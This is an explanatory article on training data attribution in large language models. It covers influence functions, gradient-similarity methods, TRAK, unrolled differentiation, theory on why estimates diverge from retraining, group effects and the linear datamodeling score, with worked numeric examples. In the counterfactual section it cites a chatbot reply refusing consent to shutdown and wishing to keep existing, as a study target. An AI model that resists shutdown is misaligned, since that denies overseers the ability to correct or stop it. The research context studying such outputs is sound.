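# Testing training data attribution in large language models against retraining

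## What an attribution score claims, and what could check it

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. For a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, the examples are passages of text, sometimes hundreds of millions of them. The behaviour might be a false statement or a correct piece of arithmetic. People use attribution to look for mislabelled or poisoned data, and to judge whether a model copied an answer or put it together from many sources. A method returns one number per example. As *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains, the number's size is usually read as the strength of the influence, and its sign as whether the example reinforced or opposed the behaviour.

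Training repeatedly adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower a quantity called the loss. The loss on a text is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to it, so a low loss means a high probability. Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous general corpus and takes most of the computation. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers.

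### The counterfactual

Asked by a user whether it consents to being shut down, a chatbot replies that it does not and would rather go on existing. This is one of the outputs that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) set out to trace to training examples. Every passage in the corpus nudged the parameters and so had some part in the reply, which means that the question of which examples produced it, taken literally, has no useful answer. A more precise question is how much less probable the reply would have become if the developers had retrained the model without one particular passage. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this form of the question into deep learning, and most later methods try to answer it without retraining.

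The query is the output under investigation, usually the loss on one text or answer. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a fixed completion after a fixed prompt, which is the same quantity with the sign flipped. A score for the shutdown reply therefore concerns only the probability of those exact words. Using it to study a general reluctance to be switched off requires assuming that the words are a fair proxy for that reluctance.

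Write $L_q$ for the query loss. The leave-one-out effect of a training example $m$ is then

$$\Delta_m = L_q(\text{model trained without } m) - L_q(\text{model trained on everything}).$$

From here on, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the query loss, so the example supported the output. Papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang measure the effect of giving an example more weight, which adds a minus sign and makes the scores of helpful examples negative. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also give helpful examples negative scores in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) call examples that lower the query loss "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents", and later papers have kept those names.

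The effect of removing a group is the same difference, measured with the whole group removed. Nearly all methods predict it by summing the members' scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) observe in *TRAK* that some methods adopt this additivity as an axiom, while influence functions assume it implicitly by treating the query loss as a linear function of the weights on the training examples. In both cases additivity is an assumption, and it can fail badly, as the worked example below shows.

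The counterfactual is also ambiguous, because two training runs on identical data end in different models if their random initial parameters and data order differ. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as the average change over many fresh runs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the term single-model attribution for the change in one specific run, with the initialization and data order held fixed. Under the averaged definition, part of any particular model's behavior is not attributable to data, and no method could predict it.

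### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used them to find data points that had an outsized effect on a fitted model. They estimate how the best-fitting parameters would change if a training example were removed. The method uses calculus to find how fast those parameters change when the example's weight in the training loss is reduced by a tiny amount, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

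Suppose that training has reached the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples. At a minimum the gradients of all the examples cancel out. (The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter.) Take example $m$ away and the cancellation fails by $\frac{1}{N}\nabla L_m$, so the parameters have to move until the curvature of the loss makes up the difference. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives describing that curvature, the move is approximately $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L_m$. Multiplying by the slope of the query loss turns the parameter change into a loss change:

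$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_q(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_m(\theta^*).$$

Papers often drop the $1/N$, since it does not affect the ranking.

The rightmost factor, the example's gradient, is the push that the example exerts on the parameters. It is large for examples the model fits poorly and close to zero for those it fits well, so outliers tend to get high scores. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training points. Where those points hardly constrain the parameters, the same push changes them a lot. The query's gradient then picks out the part of that change that affects this output.

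The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, takes the most computation, but leaving it out can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang show this with a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image counts as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, even though many of the harmful images actually shared the test image's label.

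They also checked the formula against real retraining. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, they chose a misclassified test image and retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, one at a time. Predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. This second result is encouraging but a bit weaker than it looks, because the retraining continued for 30,000 steps from the already trained parameters, and a fresh run might have reached different ones. Language models also break the formula's assumption that training stops at a unique minimum, which is one reason the formula can fail to predict the effect of retraining.

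### A worked example

Take a model with one parameter, $\theta$, which predicts $y$ as $\theta x$ and has loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$ on each point. The training points are A at $(1, 1)$, B at $(1, 3)$ and C at $(2, 4)$. The best $\theta$ is the sum of the $xy$ products divided by the sum of the $x^2$ terms, which is $12/6 = 2$. At the query point $(2, 5)$, the model predicts 4 and has a loss of 0.5.

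To estimate how much B supported this prediction, we need two gradients and the Hessian. The query's gradient is $2 \times (4 - 5) = -2$, B's gradient is $1 \times (2 - 3) = -1$, and the Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 2. The influence estimate is therefore $\frac{1}{3} \times (-2) \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-1) \approx 0.33$. Refitting without B gives the exact answer. $\theta$ becomes $9/5 = 1.8$, the prediction falls to 3.6, and the query loss rises from 0.5 to 0.98, so the true leave-one-out effect is 0.48.

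| Points removed | $\theta$ after refitting | Query loss | Exact change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.50 | | |
| A | 2.2 | 0.18 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.98 | +0.48 | +0.33 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 4.50 | +4.00 | +0.33 |

For single points, the estimate gets the signs and the order right. The error for B has two parts. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing B reduces that curvature, so the formula predicts that $\theta$ will drop by 0.167 when the true drop is 0.2. It also treats the query loss as a straight line, although the loss curves upwards. For A, these two errors nearly cancel by chance.

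The model fits C perfectly, so C has zero gradient and a score of zero, and removing it alone changes nothing. But removing C together with B raises the query loss by 4, about twelve times what the summed scores predict, because C was holding the line in place. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes the general problem that deleting a group can move the optimum a long way, which makes a first-order estimate inaccurate. The paper adds second-order terms to correct for this.

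Now suppose the training set holds a hundred copies of each point. The estimate for removing one copy of B is 0.00333, and the exact change is 0.00334. The approximation is therefore excellent for a single example in a large dataset, at least when the loss has this simple bowl shape. Removing all hundred copies of B still raises the query loss by 0.48, against a summed estimate of 0.33. Garima and colleagues make a related objection to the leave-one-out question, that deleting one of several near-copies does almost nothing even though together they matter a lot. I would not expect this to be rare in web text, where duplicates are common.

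### The methods

The exact formula can't be computed even for a modest language model. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The methods below differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

Gradient similarity scores an example using only its gradient and the query's, by taking either their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) call these Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos in *dattri*. The justification is that a training step on example $m$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the query loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_m$, so a positive dot product means that the step helped. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up these products over several checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). In its ideal form, it splits the total fall in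 query loss during a run among the examples that produced it. TracIn therefore describes a run that happened, while leave-one-out measures what would change if an example were removed, so a poor match with retraining does not quite refute TracIn.

EK-FAC keeps the Hessian but approximates its structure. It treats the network's layers as independent and describes each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the size of the curvature along the directions these matrices define. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately. They also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature to keep its inverse stable.

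TRAK, by Park and colleagues, approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which turns the problem into a logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It compresses those gradients by random projection and applies an existing leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. It averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce training noise, and finally sets small scores to zero.

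Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues built TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). TrackStar rescales each gradient with statistics from the optimizer, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, and applies a curvature correction that reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. It then scales every gradient to length one, so that passages with unusually large gradients do not turn up for every query. The resulting score is a cosine, which can rank passages but is no longer a predicted change in loss.

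SOURCE and MAGIC analyze the training run instead of just its endpoint. Unrolled differentiation gives an example slightly less weight and tracks how that change affects every later update and the final parameters. It doesn't assume that training converged, and it can account for when the example appeared. SOURCE, from Bae and colleagues, reduces the computation required by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature within each as statistically constant. Their experiments used six checkpoints and required roughly six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. With only one segment, the method nearly reduces to an ordinary damped influence function.

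MAGIC, from Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative exactly, with the initialization and data order fixed. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights doesn't change the derivative drastically, and standard procedures sometimes need adjusting first. Predicting the effect of removing data entirely is still a linear extrapolation from the exact derivative.

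### Two baselines without gradients

RepSim, short for representation similarity, runs a training example and the query through the model and compares their hidden activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Examples whose activations are close to the query's get high scores. RepSim takes little compute because it needs only forward passes.

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by how many words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had not been trained on the corpus.

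Bae and colleagues object that similarity methods of this kind have no connection to the counterfactual and cannot show that an example worked against the output. Both points are fair, and they also make these methods useful baselines. If word overlap finds the relevant passages as well as a method that uses an inverse Hessian, then success on that test is weak evidence that the inverse Hessian method measures causal influence.

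### Why direct checks are rare

The obvious check is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure what changes. Each example needs a separate retrained model, which can then be used for every query. Chang and colleagues searched a corpus of 365 million passages, so measuring every leave-one-out effect for their largest model would take 365 million pretraining runs of an 8-billion-parameter network. Covering every possible group of examples would take even more. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, note that an exact solution by Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, needs $2^N$ retraining runs for $N$ examples. Even if a single run were feasible, we would learn little from it, because the effect of one passage is usually tiny compared with training noise.

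Researchers therefore test something nearby. Each substitute gives something up:

- They retrain on random subsets of the data and compare the results with the summed scores, which is the basis of the linear datamodeling score (LDS). This is still a counterfactual test, but it says little about any single example.
- They retrain only the fine-tuning stage. That leaves out pretraining, where much of a model's knowledge comes from.
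- They use small models, which they can train hundreds of times, and have to hope that the findings carry over to large ones.
- They plant facts in the training data, or pick facts whose source documents they know, and see whether a method finds those documents. A document that states a fact need not be the one that taught it to the model.
- They fine-tune on labelled data, such as a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, and count how many of the harmful ones a method retrieves for a harmful output. Here the label stands in for influence, and nobody measures whether the labelled examples were individually responsible.
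- They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a top-ranked passage and record the change in the query's probability. Chang and colleagues call this a tail-patch step. It measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from never having had it.

Fine-tuning experiments often reduce computation further with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Gradients then cover only the adapter, which makes them orders of magnitude smaller, according to Quirke and colleagues. This also limits the scores to what the adapter learned, with the rest of the model held fixed.

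Most experiments combine several of these ways to save compute. For their own accuracy test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to evaluate scores for 50 queries.

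## Theory: when influence functions should match retraining

For a model with a single best fit, the influence formula becomes exact as the change in an example's weight shrinks towards zero. Language models have no single best fit, so much of the theory since 2020 concerns what the formula computes for them and whether the result still helps predict the effect of removing a passage.

### The derivation and its assumptions

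Write $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $N$ training examples. To study example $m$, subtract an adjustable amount $\epsilon$ of its loss from the training objective:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) - \epsilon\, L_m(\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\epsilon = 1/N$ deletes the example's term. The parameter change due to removal is therefore $\theta(1/N) - \theta(0)$. Deriving this change takes four steps, and each requires an assumption.

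1. Treat $\theta(\epsilon)$ as a function of $\epsilon$. This assumes a unique minimum for each $\epsilon$.
2. Set the gradient at that minimum to zero, so that $\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) = \epsilon \nabla L_m(\theta(\epsilon))$. This assumes that training ran to convergence.
3. Differentiate both sides at $\epsilon = 0$. The left side becomes $H\,\theta'(0)$ and the right side $\nabla L_m(\theta^*)$, so $\theta'(0) = H^{-1}\nabla L_m(\theta^*)$. This assumes that the Hessian is invertible.
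4. Extrapolate in a straight line to $\epsilon = 1/N$. This assumes a change so small that curvature doesn't matter, both in the path of the parameters and in the query loss.

Multiplying the result by the query's gradient gives the formula for $\Delta_m$.

Neural networks break the first assumption. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives different parameters that compute the same function, and a network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data with many different functions. The solution that training reaches depends on where it started. The second assumption fails because developers stop training while the loss is still falling, to save compute or avoid overfitting.

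The third fails badly. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, point out that most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian (its curvatures along separate directions) are close to zero, so inverting it magnifies small errors. Others are negative, which means that the loss curves downwards in those directions and the model is not at a minimum. In their image classifier, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the undamped formula as undefined for parameters like these.

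The fourth assumption may fail for a language model, even though it looks the safest because one passage among hundreds of millions carries a tiny weight. The tiny weight only helps if the derivative it multiplies stays moderate, and that derivative can grow a great deal during training.

### What damping does

The usual fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$ and then add a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, a step called damping. $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. With the loss that language models use, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues.

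Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by $1/(\sigma + \lambda)$ instead of $1/\sigma$. This changes little where $\sigma$ is much larger than $\lambda$, but in flat directions it reduces a very large multiplier to roughly $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is very large, curvature has almost no effect and influence functions rank training examples by gradient similarity. For the classifier of Schioppa and colleagues, damping the original Hessian without switching to $G$ would have required a $\lambda$ above 5, whereas the classifier's regularization was on the order of 0.0001.

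Damping also changes what the score estimates. Adding $\lambda$ to the curvature has the same effect as adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ to the training objective, so the score describes retraining with a penalty for moving the parameters away from $\theta^*$. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, where the curvature was 2, a damping of 2 would cut the estimate for point B from 0.33 to 0.17. Damping rescales every score by the same factor when there is only one parameter, but in a model with billions of parameters it also changes how the scores rank.

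Some methods avoid the inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces it with an estimate of the covariance between the example's loss and the query's loss across parameter settings near the trained ones. Most work on language models, including work with EK-FAC, still uses some damped version of $G$.

### The fragility results

Early evidence that influence functions work for neural networks came largely from Koh and Liang's image classifier with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether they also work for other networks. They started with an iris flower classifier small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects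 of retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.508. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The correlation between influence estimates and retraining was mostly lower for larger networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter classifier and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a far deeper network. For the highest-loss test image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three of the four deepest networks had higher correlations without weight decay than with it. Changing only the test image could shift the correlation between 0.38 and 0.92.

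On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence scores and the results of retraining. But their leave-one-out retraining included two extra passes through the data. When they trained the original model for the same two extra passes with nothing removed, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. The change they attributed to deleting a photograph was therefore probably due in large part to longer training, and a perfect influence estimate would have correlated poorly with it too.

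So the low correlations had at least two possible explanations, inaccurate influence estimates or a flawed procedure for validating them. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) examined the second possibility in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. A year earlier, another group had broken the discrepancy down into separate components.

### Five sources of the gap to retraining

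In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) start from retraining without the example and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate. Each change contributes one part of the total difference between the two.

| Source of difference | What changes at this step |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of fresh random ones |
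| Proximity gap | A damping penalty keeps the parameters near where they started |
| Non-convergence gap | The objective holds the model's predictions in place instead of fitting the data further |
| Linearization error | A straight-line extrapolation replaces actual optimization |
| Solver error | An approximate inverse replaces the exact one |

They call the first three parts "gaps" because these steps change the question being answered, while the last two are errors in answering the new question. Across classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling, the three gaps accounted for most of the difference. For logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions, all five parts were small. The study's only language model was a two-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of English text. For this model, the non-convergence gap was the largest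 part.

The one-parameter model also illustrates the non-convergence gap. The training points are again A at (1, 1), B at (1, 3) and C at (2, 4), and the query is at (2, 5). Suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ and stops at $\theta = 1.5$, before reaching the optimum at $\theta = 2$. The best fit to B alone is $\theta = 3$, so B pulled the parameter upwards throughout training.

| What happens to the stopped model | $\theta$ | Query loss | Change |
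|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 | 2.00 | |
| Train on to convergence without B | 1.80 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| Remove B but hold the predictions in place | 1.20 | 3.38 | +1.38 |
| Repeat the short run from the start without B | 1.23 | 3.21 | +1.21 |
| Influence formula | | | +1.00 |

The fourth row assumes very small gradient steps, the same stopping time, and unchanged weights on A and C. Continuing training to convergence gives the wrong sign, as if B had been harming the prediction, because the prediction still had far to rise and most of that rise happened without B. The influence formula gets the sign right. Bae and colleagues argue that when this gap causes a mismatch, influence functions are more useful than the retraining they fail to match, and they are clearly right in this example.

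The argument doesn't extend to the warm-start gap. Someone who asks what removing the passage would do wants to know if a fresh training run without it would have reached a completely different solution.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The third row of the table is an instance of the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped, and $f_i(\theta)$ the model's output on training example $i$. The PBRF is

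$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f_i(\theta), f_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L_m(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2 .$$

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training set. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. For a language model, minimizing it amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The second term pushes up the loss on example $m$, and the third is the damping penalty.

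By construction, the stopped parameters minimize this objective at $\epsilon = 0$. $D_i$ has zero gradient at the old output, so the network's own curvature drops out there and the objective's Hessian is exactly $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix, a convenient substitute for the Hessian of the training loss, is therefore exact for this objective, and differentiating the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the damped Gauss–Newton influence function with no further approximation.

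Influence functions match the PBRF well in practice. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with measured changes in test loss after removing a random example. The correlations ran from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch, from −0.28 to 0.51 with retraining from the trained parameters, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. With only twenty deletions per model, most of the retraining correlations can't be distinguished from zero, but the PBRF correlations clearly can. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, down to 0.52, which suggests that a few large effects account for part of the agreement.

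A high correlation with the PBRF arguably proves little, because the PBRF was built so that influence functions would approximate it. The correlation shows only that the linear extrapolation and the solver are accurate, not that the PBRF is worth knowing.

When applied to removal, the PBRF describes a kind of unlearning. It starts with the finished model and makes one passage less probable while changing everything else as little as possible. Learning a data point and then unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, a forum post based partly on conversations with Roger Grosse, one of the researchers behind the PBRF. If the passage taught the model something early on that shaped how it learned from later text, the later learning stays in place. The first term also penalizes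 changes to the predictions of a model trained *with* the passage. If the passage taught the model a fact that it now uses to predict hundreds of other passages, retraining without it might lose those predictions, but the PBRF discourages losing them.

Some uses don't require influence functions to match retraining. In an experiment from the same post, 10% of a set of handwritten digits had wrong labels, and ranking the images by their influence on their own loss put about 60% of the mislabelled ones in the top tenth. Finding suspicious data this way only requires bad examples to have unusual scores. The post's author would use influence functions to form hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would alter a model's behaviour, but sees no strong evidence that they predict the results of those changes. Grosse and colleagues took the PBRF as the target for their large-model work, so the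 same restriction applies to their scores.

### Predictions that fade as training continues

Schioppa and colleagues analyze the training run. They first show that the lack of convexity matters less than it seems. If the Hessian is invertible at a stationary point (a place where the gradient is zero), slightly reweighting an example creates a new stationary point nearby. The influence formula correctly gives the new point's location, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

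They then ask how far apart two training runs drift when one gives an example slightly different weight. A change at one step alters the parameters, which alters the gradients at every later step. TracIn leaves out this knock-on effect, because it adds up the steps as if each were independent of those before. With a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ and learning rates $\eta_s$, the distance between the two runs after $T$ steps is at most

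$$C\,\epsilon \sum_{s<T} \eta_s \Big(1 + \exp\big(2A \sum_{s<T}\eta_s\big)\Big),$$

where $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change and $C$ how strongly the perturbation acts on the gradient. The bound grows exponentially with the total amount of training. An upper bound like this can be far too pessimistic, so they measured the drift. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training BERT, an early language model, on sentiment classification, and ResNet on photographs. Data order and other randomness stayed fixed. The distance did grow exponentially in both cases, quickly at first and then more slowly.

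To test how this affects influence scores, the paper computed scores for 32 training and 16 test examples at a fixed checkpoint, reduced the weight of each training example in turn by 0.01, and continued training. For BERT, the scores correlated strongly with the real changes in loss after a few steps, but the correlation then dropped and stayed around zero. For ResNet, the correlation began lower and declined steadily. The paper concludes that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of further training, and that judging them by retraining from scratch is a mistake. Consistent with this, fine-tuning BERT for up to 50 steps on relabelled influential examples corrected its errors much more often than fine-tuning on relabelled random examples.

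That conclusion does not hold for every first-order method. The scores in the fading experiment were computed at the starting checkpoint and did not account for the training steps that followed. Unrolled differentiation does account for those steps, and MAGIC, which does so exactly, predicts the results of whole fine-tuning runs almost perfectly when little data is removed. To make training smooth enough for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes train the model for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, so attribution covers only the data used afterwards. Exponential drift therefore seems to be a real but avoidable hazard of ordinary training.

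### This model, or an average new one

The purpose of the attribution determines whether to ask about one specific training run or the average over fresh runs. Someone investigating a harmful reply from a deployed chatbot wants to know how that particular model would have differed with different training data. For a developer choosing data for the next model, the average is more useful because the next run will have its own random seed.

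Let $g$ be the query loss after training on some changed dataset, and $\hat g$ a method's prediction of it. If the seed is free to vary, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g - g)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat g - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(g - \mathbb{E}[g])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

A better method can shrink the first part. The second is training noise, which is zero when the seed is fixed, so in principle a method could be exactly right. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the single-model problem is also harder. Averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over many seeds would give the average effect too, but a perfect method for the average might not reliably predict the effect on any particular model.

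The single-model answer can still be hard to interpret. If training is so sensitive that any tiny change produces a different model, then deleting the passage would have a definite effect on this model, but so would deleting almost anything else. The investigator would learn almost nothing from that effect about what the passage contributed.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as drawing one model from a distribution that the dataset determines, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. This change can be summarised by the change in the mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. The most influential example can depend on the measure. In a small regression task, removing one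 point moved the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. An attribution method that reports only changes in the mean would miss this increase in variance.

They interpret the fragility results as showing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose retraining on identical data moves the query loss with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one passage raises the average loss by 0.001. It would take about 20,000 runs with the passage and 20,000 without it to measure that increase with a standard error of half its size. With only a handful of retrained models, even a perfect method's measured correlation would be near zero. Noise can therefore explain a low correlation, but it gives no reason to trust the scores.

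The paper proves that, as training continues with a shrinking learning rate, the derivative that unrolled differentiation computes converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is completely flat. The proof does not assume convexity, but it requires that training settle into a local minimum rather than a saddle point, that the example exert no push along flat directions, and that the nonzero curvatures stay well away from zero. In a regression task on concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component barely mattered.

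So influence functions can approximate the effect of removing data in some networks with many minima, by shifting each trained model within its own minimum. The theorem is harder to apply to a large language model, because pretraining stops long before this limit and eigenvalues crowded near zero are hard to reconcile with the last condition. The theorem doesn't contradict the exponential drift measured by Schioppa and colleagues, since it concerns a run that has settled and they studied runs whose parameters were still changing, which pretraining looks more like.

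### When effects add up

The discussion so far has covered single examples, but most practical questions concern groups of examples, such as all the text from one website or author, or every page that states a certain fact. Adding up the scores of the examples in a group gives accurate results for some groups and badly wrong results for others.

Duplicates show the failure most clearly. Suppose that a model has one parameter $\phi$, initially 0, that only matters for one obscure fact. Two identical training passages state the fact, and each has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\phi - 1)^2$. The query asks for the fact and has the same loss. Training to convergence brings $\phi$ to 1 and the query loss to 0. If we remove one copy, the other still brings $\phi$ to 1, so each passage has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But the model learned the fact entirely from these two passages, and if we remove both,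 $\phi$ stays at 0 and the query loss is 0.5. The influence formula also gives each passage a score of zero, because its gradient is zero at $\phi = 1$, like point C's.

The exact zeros depend on convergence. Suppose instead that the model sees each passage once, and each copy moves $\phi$ halfway to 1. Then $\phi$ reaches 0.75 with both copies, 0.5 with one and 0 with none. Removing one copy now raises the query loss by 0.094, and removing both raises it by 0.469, two and a half times the sum of the separate effects. A duplicated passage would therefore get some credit, but too little. This case is probably more realistic, since language models see much of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

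For linear regression, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact relation. Let $h$ be the leverage of one copy, a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly a training point determines the model's prediction at that same point. If there are $c$ copies, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c}{\text{effect of removing one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1 - ch}.$$

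If the effects simply added, this ratio would be $c$. With two copies and a leverage of 0.001, the ratio is 2.002, so adding works well. With two copies and a leverage of 0.45, it is 11. With 900 copies and a leverage of 0.001, it is about 9,000, ten times what addition would give. Whether effects add depends on $ch$, the group's total share of the evidence on some point. They add when plenty of other data would lead the model to the same prediction, but not when the group holds nearly all the evidence. Hu and colleagues also describe the reverse case, cancellation, in which removing two influential points together changes the prediction less than removing one of them.

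Summed scores can work better than this on real groups. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They chose many of the groups to be coherent, for example by clustering similar points. Summed scores ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 or more, even though the sums were often far too small. The researchers could not explain why, since their theory allows summed scores to have the wrong sign, and they built artificial datasets in which the ranking breaks down. They left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. In Bae and colleagues' experiments with a small neural network, the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

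Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum by adding a term for each pair of examples. The term is large when both examples would move the model in ways that affect the query similarly. In their tests on small classifiers, up to a nine-layer ResNet, the corrected scores tracked the results of group retraining substantially better than plain sums did. The correction accounts for the curvature of the query loss but not for the curvature lost with the removed data. In the one-parameter example trained to convergence, it raises the estimate for point B from 0.33 to 0.39, against a true effect of 0.48. It adds nothing for the two perfectly fitted duplicates because it is computed from their gradients, which have vanished.

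Random groups are the easiest case for a summed score. Koh and colleagues expect that removing even a fairly large random subset will leave the parameters close to where they were, because the remaining data still resembles the full set. Random removal also rarely deletes every source of a repeated fact. If a fact appears in ten passages and a test deletes a random half of the corpus, it will remove all ten about once in a thousand tries. A method can therefore predict the effects of random deletions well and still fail to predict what would happen if every source of a particular fact were removed.

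## How the linear datamodeling score works and how noisy it is

Most retraining tests use random subsets of the training set. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. The LDS measures how well an attribution method's scores predict which of these subsets will produce a model that does well on the query.

The linear datamodeling score was meant to replace three older checks. Reading the top-ranked examples is subjective, and measuring leave-one-out effects takes too much compute for large models. When attribution scores are tested on some other job, such as finding mislabelled data, the results can depend on the details of that job. The linear datamodeling score builds on *Datamodels* (2022), in which Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of the training data and fitted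 a simple formula to the results.

### The calculation

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, each with the same fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. Half is the usual choice.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, such as the log-probability of the right answer. To reduce training noise, researchers usually repeat this with several random seeds and average the outputs.
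3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
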